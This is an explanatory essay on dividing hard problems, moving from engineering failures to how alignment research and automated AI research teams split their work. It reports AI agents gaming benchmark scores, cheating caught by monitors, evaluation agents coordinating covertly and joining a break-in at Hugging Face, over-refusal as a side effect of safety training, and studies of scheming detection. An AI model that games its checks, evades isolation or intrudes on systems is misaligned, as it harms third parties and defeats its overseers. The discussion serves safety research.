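Modular software depends on interfaces, which are written rules about what one part may send to another and what it will get back. An interface requiring the day to come first would have prevented the problem between the two programmers with incompatible date formats. An interface needs to cover only the ways the parts affect each other, so it works best when these are few and well understood. The lander's requirements omitted the connection that mattered, which was the effect of a leg's movement on a flag in the software.

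Frequent tests of the whole product also matter. If a car comes off the line with a door that won't close, workers can see the problem the same day and check the repair on thousands of later cars. Programmers can run a complete program many times a day. These tests can expose a flawed division of the work as well as bad work on a single subtask. Mars Polar Lander, by contrast, had only one landing, and its engineers could rehearse only pieces of it on Earth. Manufacturers have corrected today's production lines many times, so the success of those lines does not show that people usually divide a new problem well at the first attempt.

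Even when a problem divides cleanly, dividing it that way is not always best. Rivkin and Siggelkow also simulated a firm whose eight decisions formed two independent groups of four. The firm did better when each department handled decisions from both groups than when each handled one complete group, provided that a chief executive chose among the departments' proposals. The overlap kept each department from settling on its choices too soon. Without the chief executive, the mixed arrangement did worst of all. Rivkin and Siggelkow compare this with Toyota, which kept its traditional departments and had senior engineers coordinate them, while some American carmakers reorganised around separate modules. Toyota's car development was still the most efficient in the industry when they wrote.

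### What carries over to AI agents

Researchers disagree about whether human bureaucracies are a fair model for teams of AI agents, but some of these failures don't depend on the workers being human. A lead agent that summarises a long set of requirements for its workers can omit a clause, as the lander's engineers did. If the workers write their tests from the summary, the tests will omit the clause too. The hidden-profile results apply most directly to AI agents, because researchers have observed the same failure in language models.

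Working conditions also contributed to the failure. Many of the people who developed the lander worked 60 hours a week, a few worked 80, and many key areas had only one specialist. JPL thought these conditions led to a breakdown in communication between groups. AI agents do not get tired, and a company can afford to have a second agent compare the system requirements with the software requirements line by line. That comparison would probably have found the missing clause. It would not have revealed that unfolding the legs produces a false signal, because neither document mentioned that signal.

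Agents also have no careers or departmental budgets to protect, but developers can give them equally narrow incentives by scoring each agent only on its own subtask. An agent trained this way has the same reason as a department in the simulation to refuse a change that would help the whole project but worsen its own results.

Human organisations and teams of AI agents may differ most in how easily they can reorganise. The stockbroker Charles Schwab set up a separate online business in 1995 and merged it back into the main firm in 1998. A team of agents can divide a task one way, work for an hour, pool its results and start again with a different division. A new team also has no old meetings or reporting lines to preserve, although every copy of a model brings habits from training, including how to divide a familiar kind of problem. Fast reorganisation helps most when the team can tell which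 division worked better. The simulated firm could measure its overall performance in every round, whereas the lander's engineers would have learned whether their plan worked only when the spacecraft reached Mars.

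## How is alignment research being divided, and could the division be wrong?

Researchers have proposed several ways to divide the alignment problem, but they have not agreed on a top-level split. At least one of them later called part of his own proposal a mistake.

### Outer and inner alignment

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues divided the alignment problem into outer and inner alignment. Training changes most AI systems to improve their score on a formula, called a loss function or reward function, that rates what they do. Outer alignment means choosing a function that matches what the designers want. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue what that function rewards, rather than something else that happened to score well in training.

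Suppose a trainer wants an agent to collect gold coins in mazes and rewards it each time it touches one. Outer alignment fails if the trainer mistakes brass coins for gold and rewards both. Inner alignment fails if the trainer rewards only gold, but the agent learns to seek anything round and shiny because every such object in the training mazes was a gold coin.

If both parts succeed, the system pursues what people want, but it may still not do what they want. A medical system could have the right goal, healthy patients, and still recommend a fatal dose because its model of the drug is wrong. The split therefore needs a domain assumption that the system is competent enough to avoid serious accidents. Many researchers treat competence as a separate problem, which is reasonable as long as somebody is working on it. Others have proposed changing the second part to require that the system perform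 well under the scoring function in every situation it meets, whatever goal it has.

### Turner's objection

In *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2022), Alex Turner criticised the plan of writing an objective so good that a very capable system can safely maximise it, and then training a system to care about nothing else. He argued that neither step is necessary and that each may be harder than the whole alignment problem.

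Suppose a system's objective is to maximize an evaluator's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce. Plans that fool the evaluator into a high estimate serve this objective even if they produce no diamonds, and a more capable system can find more of them. Turner was 95% confident that such objectives would always be exploitable in this way. Nobody had found a safe objective even for making diamonds or copying a single strawberry, so Turner doubted that the complexity of human values was the main obstacle.

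Turner also denied that the reward has to describe the goal. Reward shapes what goes on inside a system, as a chisel shapes a statue, and doesn't have to resemble the result. People have reward circuits in their brains, but they come to care about their friends and many other things besides the signals from those circuits. In Turner's view, the only process known to have produced human values was therefore a failure of inner alignment.

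If this is right, the split may contain no decomposition error, since solving both parts could still solve the problem. It would be a bad split because it makes the work harder. Even a sound split helps only if it makes success more likely than a direct attempt would.

A researcher working on one part of the problem may find it hard to recognise that the division is wrong. Someone who spends years trying and failing to write a safe objective may conclude that alignment is extremely hard, though the same failures would occur if alignment were fairly easy by another route. Turner argued that repeated failure at outer alignment, the task of specifying such an objective, does little to distinguish these possibilities.

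Turner did notice the problem with the division, though, after working on one of the parts. Turner had proved theorems about rewards and had hoped to find an objective that is safe to maximise because it penalises seeking power. Unlike the solvers in factored cognition, Turner knew the whole plan and was free to question it. Hubinger had also changed his mind. Turner quotes him as saying that "our biggest mistake" in choosing the two terms was building in the assumption that people should start with a safe scoring function and then train a system to optimise it.

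### Do the parts really separate?

Another objection is that a complete list of necessary subgoals may still divide a problem in the wrong places. Ideally, teams could work independently because each subproblem would involve only a few components of the system, such as the training data, the reward function, the network's design or the training algorithm. Outer alignment would ideally depend only on the reward function, and inner alignment only on the network's design, its initial settings and the training algorithm.

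The coin example shows why this is difficult. The trainer might add mazes that contain brass discs and give no reward for touching them, so that the agent stops seeking every shiny disc. This would fix an inner alignment failure by changing the training data, although inner alignment was supposed to depend only on the network and the algorithm. In a dialogue that Turner wrote and Hubinger approved as a reasonable account of his views, Hubinger's side expects trainers to need extra reward data like this to rule out silver coins.

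Defenders of the split between outer and inner alignment have several replies. In an interview that Turner quotes, Christiano treated the split as a two-step plan for one kind of alignment strategy. He did not think people could generally sort a system's parts into outer and inner. On this view, the terms help people plan but need not describe how a finished system works.

Solving subproblems can also be useful even if their solutions will never fit together. The researchers who developed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, started with systems that each had one desirable property. They then combined more and more of these properties until one system had them all. The final system has no separate part for each property, but the earlier work helped them find it.

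Turner's imagined defender also argues that rewarding good outcomes often works without a detailed theory of training. A programmer can reward a chess program for winning and leave the rest to the algorithm. Turner accepted this for chess, where a computer can check who has won, but doubted that it would work for a general system whose results are much harder to judge. A reader who reviewed the essay agreed that rewards shape a system only indirectly, but thought this made alignment harder because it gives people less control over the result.

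The disagreement is partly about how training works, which experiments could help resolve. But more progress on either subproblem would not settle whether the division was good. Turner's criticism is strongest against attempts to build a perfect objective and weaker against using the two terms to look for problems.

### Starting from a safety argument

The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, divides the problem using safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system poses an acceptably low risk. The team sketches a safety case for a promising approach and uses the sketch to identify gaps. It expects to be able to state many of these gaps as well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science. It then looks for outside researchers with the right expertise.

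In a talk called *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau of the institute described dividing a safety case into the assumptions it needs, the experiments that would test them and the methods researchers still have to develop. This division comes closer to meeting the condition for a sound split than the one into outer and inner alignment, because the plan includes the domain assumptions, so an outsider can read them and object to one.

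One problem UK AISI describes is that the people who judge an AI system's outputs can make systematic mistakes. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements, so it can learn from the mistakes to approve outputs that are subtly wrong or manipulative. The institute suggests representing such mistakes mathematically, either as cases where the person sees only part of the situation or as cases where the AI system can carry out computations that would take the person too long.

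A computer scientist can prove theorems about either version without knowing much about alignment. The theorems help only if real mistakes resemble the ones in the mathematical model. If people approve bad answers mainly because the answers flatter them, a correct proof about hidden information may not apply, and no one could tell this from the proof alone. Whoever maintains the safety case has to check that the problem given to the computer scientist is still the one the safety case depends on.

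UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, which accompanies an international fund of more than £15 million, is not meant to be a complete list of problems. It deliberately concentrates on areas that the institute thinks the field underrates. UK AISI acknowledges that many of the questions concern debate (AI systems arguing against each other before a judge) and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily assess). The institute plans to describe other areas in similar detail and will fund projects that are not on the list.

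That is a sensible policy for a funder trying to fill gaps, but solving every listed problem would not complete a safety argument. The method also works best for gaps between steps that somebody has written down. If the author of a sketch never considers how multiple copies of a system behave together, the argument may look complete without that step.

### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic has gone further and given subproblems to AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, give the details of the spring 2026 study mentioned earlier, in which nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents looked for ways to train a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

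PGR = (result − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct answers − weak teacher's score)

If the weak teacher scores 60%, and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct answers, a method that reaches 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.75. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 hours of combined agent time that cost about $18,000.

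The researchers chose the problem and the score, and also compared two ways of organising the agents. The team improved faster and finished with a higher score when each agent started with a different assigned research direction than when all of them chose freely. Without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own predictions. But early trials suggested that prescribing the steps of the work often made results worse.

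The agents also found ways to raise the score that revealed nothing about how a weak supervisor can guide a strong system. On a set of mathematics problems, they discovered that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. On programming problems, they grouped the solutions by which model had written them and worked out which groups were more often right. The score depended on the assumption that only better use of the weak teacher or of the strong model's own abilities could raise it, which was false for these two sets of problems. The researchers noticed this because they looked at the methods as well as the scores, and they used the chat data for the main search instead.

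The researchers then tried two of the agents' chat methods on mathematics and programming, without letting the agents redesign them. One worked on both, but the other failed on programming because it relied on the strong model's unaided predictions, which were much poorer for programming than for mathematics. The researchers also tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance, though they suspected that a better way of drawing out the model's preferences might have helped.

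Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting them. Because an evaluation defines the subtask that agents work on, this somewhat supports the view that how the work is divided limits results. But it is a judgement from one project, and the researchers did not measure how much a better evaluation would have improved results compared with better agents.

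### Ten failures, each with its own team

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour. They assigned each kind to a separate team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap to a perfect score each team's best method closed.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
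|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | states something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | follows an instruction hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request in a deceptive wrapping | 67% |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% |
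| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Each failure had three to five benchmarks (standard scored tests). If a model scored 0.6 on a benchmark before training and 0.8 afterwards, the method closed half of the gap to a perfect 1. The team's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the three gaps has an ordinary average of 47% but a geometric mean of 33%. If it leaves even one benchmark unimproved, the overall score is zero. Agents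 therefore gained little by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another Claude model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's own questions. The agent then trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it. The results went to a forum and a leaderboard that the five agents shared. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped. In a test on sycophancy, removing the forum lowered the best score from 23.3% to 17.1%, but each figure comes from a single run.

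Across the ten failures, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. A monitor caught cheating in 39 cases, most often an agent resubmitting the same model hoping for a higher score by chance. None of these cases became a reported result.

For every failure, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents never saw. The researchers then used Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test to try to provoke the misbehaviour. In conversations of one, three and five turns, the selected methods did better than no training in almost every case. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

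To compare the agents with people, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was unequal, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

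Giving agents a human idea as a starting point did not help either. In a further test on jailbreaks, five agents, each given a different human idea, began with a wider range of methods, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts and the final scores were no better. Different starting directions did help in the spring study, but it used different problems and Claude models, so it isn't clear why the results differed.

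The researchers made the division themselves, choosing failures that were widely studied and that a deployed model might plausibly show, and they checked each benchmark by hand. They suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine the best ones. They limit their claim to well-characterised failures that existing tests can measure, partly because Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated work on harder-to-judge questions could contain undetected errors. They do not claim that fixing the ten failures would make a system aligned, so the list would be a flawed division only if someone treated it as complete.

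### A fix that passed the held-out test

The design can reveal some flaws in how the researchers divided a single failure into benchmarks. To see why they needed several benchmarks, they ran one team on prompt injection with only one. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model did worse than before training.

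The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the usual held-out test. A researcher with only that test and the original benchmark would have seen two excellent results and probably approved the method, because only the other two benchmarks revealed the method's narrowness.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams, each with eight agents, worked on different benchmarks. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but its best method made almost no difference, on average, on three tests the team had never seen. The agents had done their assigned task, and the fault was in using one benchmark to represent jailbreaks as a whole. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible.

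The researchers also deliberately required the held-out test for each failure, and the Petri audit, to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks. This makes them good tests of whether a method works in new situations, but they were not designed to show whether "deception" had left out an important kind of deception. For example, a model may lie because it is under pressure or because somebody has told it to, and a fix for one may not fix the other. The tests also could not show whether the list of ten failures had left one out altogether.

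### Working on ten failures at once

The main experiment also had no recombination step. The researchers assigned each failure to a model that had plenty of room to improve on it, so the ten fixes went into five different small models, and nobody combined all ten in one model. Each team measured only the failure it was assigned and the model's general ability. As Chen and colleagues note, a method could have made a different failure worse without affecting its score.

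Even the checks on general ability could miss losses that build up over several fixes. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, and a method was likely to fail the check only if it lost more than roughly 11 to 13 points. If a developer applied several such fixes to one model and compared each version only with the one before, every version could pass while the total loss became large.

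The researchers used two longer runs to address the problem of interactions. Twelve agents spent a week on a 32-billion-parameter model, and another twelve spent a week on a 72-billion-parameter model. A Petri audit scored ten failures together. The agents' score depended on how many of the ten improved and by how much, so an agent that improved only one could get at most a tenth of the credit for it.

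The joint runs did not cover the same ten problems as the main study. Both lists included deception, concealing uncertainty and sycophancy, but the joint runs had problems such as self-harm, child safety and emotional reliance in place of others such as power seeking, prompt injection and reward hacking. The results therefore cannot show whether the main study's ten fixes would work together.

They do show how often reducing some failures worsened others. Harmful uplift, which means helping a user to do harm, worsened most often, in 135 of 340 attempts on the smaller model and 51 of 227 on the larger one. Most of these losses were slight. A rule against significant losses on any of the ten failures rejected only two attempts on the smaller model and none on the larger, and many attempts improved all ten.

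The serious conflict was between fixing the listed failures and keeping the model helpful, which wasn't on the list. A model can avoid most kinds of harmful answer by refusing to answer, so the researchers also measured how often it refused harmless requests. On the smaller model, the best method that passed every check closed 21.6% of the gap. Another method closed 48.0% and did better on nine of the ten failures, but the researchers rejected it under their rule against making the model much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected attempts on that model, 69 broke this rule.

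Without the rule, the agents would have had good reason to prefer the 48.0% method, and nine of the ten scores would have supported that choice. Those scores would not have shown that the plan had left out helpfulness. The researchers avoided the error because they already knew that safety training can make models refuse too much.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten failures at once. This training closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released model. This is evidence that agents can combine fixes in a powerful model, but only for the failures that the audit measured. Anthropic acknowledges that the failures in the study were narrower than those in real use, and gives political bias as an example it did not measure.

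### A failure missing from the list

An incident from July 2026 shows what such a list can leave out. METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. Hundreds of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

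Parts of this behaviour fit the August list. Seeking information about the scoring is close to reward hacking, and breaking into another company's computers could count as power seeking. But the list has no entry for unsanctioned coordination between agents, and the Petri audits tested one model in one conversation. A model could do well on tests for all ten failures even if nobody had tested how a thousand copies of it behave when they find a way to communicate. The imaginary company that tested single copies before deploying thousands skipped the same test.

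The comparison is only an illustration. The agents in the incident belonged to a different company, nobody had trained them with the methods from the August study, and Anthropic's researchers did not offer their list as a test of whether a system is safe to deploy. Better training against reward hacking might also have prevented the break-in by removing the motive for it.

Researchers who know about the incident can write a benchmark for coordination, and a team of agents can then improve the score. Until someone identifies a failure, the agents have nothing to optimise, as Chen and colleagues say of rare and unknown failures in general. They propose, among other things, training a model on the failures of earlier generations of AI systems to predict those of the next. This might identify some failures before they cause harm, but a model that learns from past failures will probably be least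 reliable at predicting those with no precedent.

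## Would automated research hide a flawed split longer than human research does?

Human researchers can also work within a flawed framework for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physicists abandoned this idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Until then, a physicist could measure a property of light correctly without learning that the aether did not exist. Automated research could therefore improve on human research by exposing such flaws sooner, even if it doesn't avoid them.

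### Five reasons errors could be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI expect the opposite. In the programme they describe, people and copies of one AI agent study whether the next agent is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the overall safety assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the next agent, which then helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume the agents doing the research are not scheming, so their argument is about honest mistakes.

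Some research tasks are crisp, meaning that experts agree on what counts as success, as with a mathematical proof, while others are fuzzy and have no clear criteria. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, even if they can't write down a rule for it. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues think this is the case when people decide what an honesty test implies about a much more capable system. If people train agents on flawed judgements, the agents will learn to produce work with the same flaws.

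An assessment can also be wrong even if every result in it is right, because the results may share a source of error that nobody has allowed for. Humans make both kinds of mistake in their research too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why these mistakes would be harder to find in research by AI agents.

| Reason | Why errors become harder to find | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
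| Optimisation pressure | Training favours work that people approve of, so the remaining errors are the ones people miss | Single results |
| Alien mistakes | Agents go wrong in ways that human reviewers do not expect | Single results |
| Arguments people can't follow | Nobody can check the reasoning directly | Single results, and possibly the whole argument |
| More correlated research | Agents with the same weights and training data tend to err together | How results combine |
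| Research volume | More results can depend on each other in more ways | How results combine |

An alien mistake might be as simple as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not check for it. Volume is another problem. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, agents proposed 1,601 methods. Reading about each for 20 minutes would take one person 534 hours, or 13 working weeks. Checking every pair of methods for a shared assumption would require about 1.28 million comparisons.

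None of the five reasons is that agents divide problems worse than people do. Bowkis and colleagues come closest to this in a footnote, which adds steering a body of research to the hard-to-supervise tasks. Steering includes judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research is broad enough. People steer at first, but later agents invent research paradigms and metrics, and people act more like a funding body that evaluates finished work. All five reasons could then apply to the split as well. An agent that has learned in training what reviewers find convincing might propose a split that looks complete to them, and any flaw in a metric it invents would affect all later research that uses the metric.

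### Ten papers with one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues ask the reader to imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new agent is not scheming. All ten might assume the persona selection model, which is roughly the theory that training picks out one of the characters a language model has learned to play. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, but invented ones show how much a shared assumption can matter.

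Suppose the agent is initially as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper reports one test, which a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent passes one time in three. Each pass triples the odds against scheming. If the papers are independent, ten passes bring those odds to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to 1, and the chance of scheming falls below 0.002%.

Now suppose that all ten tests rest on one framing, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the agent will pass every test whether or not it is scheming. The chance that a scheming agent passes all ten is:

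0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.10002

A safe agent is still certain to pass all ten, so about a 9% chance of scheming remains. Treating the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 5,000.

Another 90 papers under the same framing would leave the chance of scheming at 9%. One more paper with the same three-to-one strength that didn't depend on the framing would lower it to about 3%. If five of the original ten papers had used a second framing, and each framing had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of scheming would be about 1%. How a programme divides its research between framings can therefore matter more than how much research it does.

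Unanimous results can even be a warning sign. Suppose that, if the framing is right, a safe agent passes each test 90% of the time and a scheming agent 30%, so a pass still favours safety by three to one. Even a safe agent will then pass all ten tests only 35% of the time, whereas in this example any agent will pass them all if the framing is wrong. Ten passes are therefore some evidence that the framing is wrong, and they leave a 19% chance of scheming. A single failure would show that the framing is right, so nine passes and one failure would leave odds of about 2,800 to 1 against scheming.

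Whether this counts as a decomposition error depends on the plan. If the plan was to deploy the agent after ten reassuring papers, the framing was one of the plan's domain assumptions and the flaw is in the split. If the plan included a warning that the papers share a framing, and the person writing the assessment ignored it, the flaw is in the recombination. Either flaw can occur without any paper's author making a mistake.

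Real dependencies can be harder to find than this one. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. Suppose each of three papers has an even chance of being wrong, and the number of wrong papers is always odd. Any two are independent, but all three are wrong a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if there were no link. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that relied on the assumption that it could not do so fails at the same time.

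Giving each AI-generated paper less weight prevents false confidence only if the number of papers stays small. This weakens one objection to the whole argument, which is that people will know AI-generated research is unreliable and might treat millions of AI papers as if they were thousands of human ones, so the main harm would be wasted work rather than false confidence. If a reader lets each paper change the odds by a factor of just 1.1 instead of 3, 116 papers will still produce odds of more than 59,049 to 1. A cautious reader has to limit how far all the papers under one framing can move the odds together, which requires knowing which papers share it.

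### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

Researchers have tested the premise about correlation more directly than the other four, though not on alignment research. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, answered 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

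Asking more models improves accuracy little when their errors have a correlation of 0.77. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by r + (1 − r)/n. With ten forecasters, averaging would therefore remove only 21% of the variance for the models (r = 0.77), compared with 72% for the human group (r = 0.2).

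The comparison with people is rough because the human range comes from earlier research on different questions. Alignment researchers may also be more alike than members of a forecasting crowd. Many have read the same papers and learned the same terms, and Bowkis and colleagues themselves count the shared biases of human reviewers as a source of correlation.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when their companies and designs differed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also treats the number of companies behind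 a group of models as a poor guide to how independently the models fail, and recommends measuring their behavior.

Asking one model many times helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around its average for each question, so averaging them removed that variation. But the average was often wrong, and different models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Combining 15 models with independent biases should shrink the bias by a factor of √15, or 3.87. On one set of questions the actual factor was 1.00, which is no improvement.

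These results support the premise that AI systems often err together, but every question was already written and had a known answer. Choosing how to divide alignment research is a different task. Models that agree on wrong forecasts might still suggest different divisions, or they might leave out the same thing every time. The closest evidence is Anthropic's spring study, in which agents left to choose their own directions soon settled on a few approaches.

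### The case against dividing hard problems

Bowkis and colleagues ask whether people would notice mistakes in divided research. In 2022, a critic of factored cognition made the more basic objection that people are bad at dividing hard problems. An AI system trained to imitate people would then be bad at it too.

The critic compared HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, to an infinite bureaucracy. Most people in bureaucracies want to help, but in the critic's view their organisations do badly because coordination is scarce and good interfaces between jobs are hard to design. A tree of well-meaning copies would have the same problems.

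Part of the evidence was a participant's account of Relay, Ought's experiment with programming puzzles. The participant said that players spent most of their turns catching up on the shared notes and repeating each other's work, until somebody, supposedly the same person most times, ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in one turn. The critic thought this matched Ought's report, though the report did not establish how many failures came from the way players divided the work.

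The critic relied more on an example from ordinary business. Suppose an owner knows what a contract should achieve but knows no law, and works with a lawyer who knows the law but not the business. An owner with legal training would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. People have had strong financial reasons to close this gap for centuries, but the critic saw no general method for doing so.

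Another sceptic described similar trouble in engineering teams. The best solution to a laser problem was sometimes to change an algorithm, and a chip problem could disappear once somebody realised the customer needed something slightly different. Ten engineers could find such solutions because they constantly explained their work to each other. The sceptic thought a hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each would have failed completely.

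The critic accepted that some problems divide well, and gave production lines and competitive markets as examples. But factored cognition has to divide the alignment problem, then its parts, and then their parts. The critic argued that the approach fails if there is even one subproblem that people cannot divide without missing something crucial.

This is a strong argument against a scheme in which nobody may work for more than 15 minutes. It is weaker against teams of AI agents, because a lead agent that can't divide a subproblem can give all of it to one agent to work on for days. An indivisible subproblem defeats the team only if it is also too large for any single solver. The critic was more hopeful about copies of a person who worked in small teams and wrote to each other on forums, especially if they could run experiments. That arrangement is much closer to how Anthropic organised its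 agents than to HCH.

The argument is also mainly about whether divided work succeeds, and many failures are obvious. When a chain of Relay players ran out of time, everybody knew the puzzle was unsolved. A subproblem that nobody can divide hides a flaw only if somebody tries to divide it anyway, loses a consideration in the split, and gets an answer that looks finished.

The critic did describe one way a tree of solvers could produce such answers. Suppose a solver near the bottom writes a striking but false argument and marks it as urgent. Each person above has to choose which messages to pass on, and is more likely to pass on convincing ones. In a very large tree, the messages that reach the top will be the most convincing of an enormous number, whether or not they are true. This resembles optimisation pressure, except that the selection happens among the solvers' messages and not in training.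 Nobody in the discussion had tested how strong the effect would be.

### Shared goals and cheap labour

One reply was that economists usually explain organisations' failures by their members' differing interests. An employee may exaggerate a success to win a promotion, and a department may hide information to protect its budget. If every member wanted the same thing, most of their models would no longer predict waste. Copies of one AI system might share a goal. They are also cheap, so a team could afford far more coordinators than a company can.

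The critic answered that start-ups of about 20 people can have coordination problems even when everybody is trying to help. Somebody else gave the example of a shared house during the Covid pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules about what each of them could do. They then replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. The negotiations mostly stopped, because each person could now see from the price how much a risk would harm the others, which they hadn't known despite their good intentions.

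The person who raised the point about interests accepted the example but did not think it settled the matter, because a team with almost unlimited labour could perhaps manage the negotiations. Team theory partly supports the critic, because a team can get stuck even when its members share a reward. But it does not show how much of the trouble in real organisations would remain if everybody shared a goal.

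Others replied that companies obviously do divide work well. One person observed that nearly all start-ups that sell for more than $100 million have over a hundred employees. The critic suspected that success leads to hiring and not the reverse, citing Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. The critic also noted that a hundred people supply a hundred times as much labour as one. A large company's success does not show that it could have managed without a few people who understood most of the problem.

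Another reply was that training a hundred people to follow a complicated procedure takes about a hundred times as much effort as training one, whereas developers need to train a model only once and can then copy it. They could therefore use much better rules for dividing and combining work than any human organisation has. The critic accepted this and said that supporters should make it central to their proposals and test it on people.

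### How automation could expose a flaw sooner

Cheap copies also let people repeat a whole project under a different split. Human researchers rarely do this, because few funders will pay for the same work twice. Anthropic's spring study cost about $18,000 in agent time, so running it under ten different splits would have cost about $180,000. If two versions reach conflicting conclusions, at least one is wrong, and people can learn this without knowing the right answer.

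Splitting the problem again helps less if the new splits tend to miss the same things as the old one. Suppose each new split has a 20% chance of revealing an omission. Ten independent attempts would reveal it with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If there is also a 50% chance that the model would omit the same consideration however it divided the problem, the probability falls to 45%, and no number of attempts could raise it above 50%. Human researchers with different training might do better with fewer attempts.

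AI agents could also see more of the whole problem than most people on a large project do. Nobody working on Mars Polar Lander connected the leg test results to the touchdown code in time. An agent could read both in minutes, along with the plan and every other report, and the HiddenBench results suggest that this would help. But access alone is not enough. The agent that calculated impossible conversion rates for a shop could see the original task and still carried on.

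The remaining reason for optimism is that AI researchers can experiment quickly. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that experiments on AI models run at the speed of computers, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings more freely than a neuroscientist can examine a brain. If a division of the problem leads to a false prediction about what a model will do, agents could discover the error within days.

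### What experiments can reach

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work, they only check whether a number, such as a benchmark score, has gone up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they interpret experiments and judge hypotheses, but new data keeps correcting them. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith considers the human record good in normal science and fairly weak in conceptual research, where disagreements can last a very long time.

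A lot of alignment research is normal science by this standard, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. But the list of conceptual tasks includes identifying threats, setting overall strategy and writing safety cases, and deciding how to divide the alignment problem is the same kind of task. The fastest experiments would therefore mostly test the work on the subtasks, and researchers would still have to judge the split by argument.

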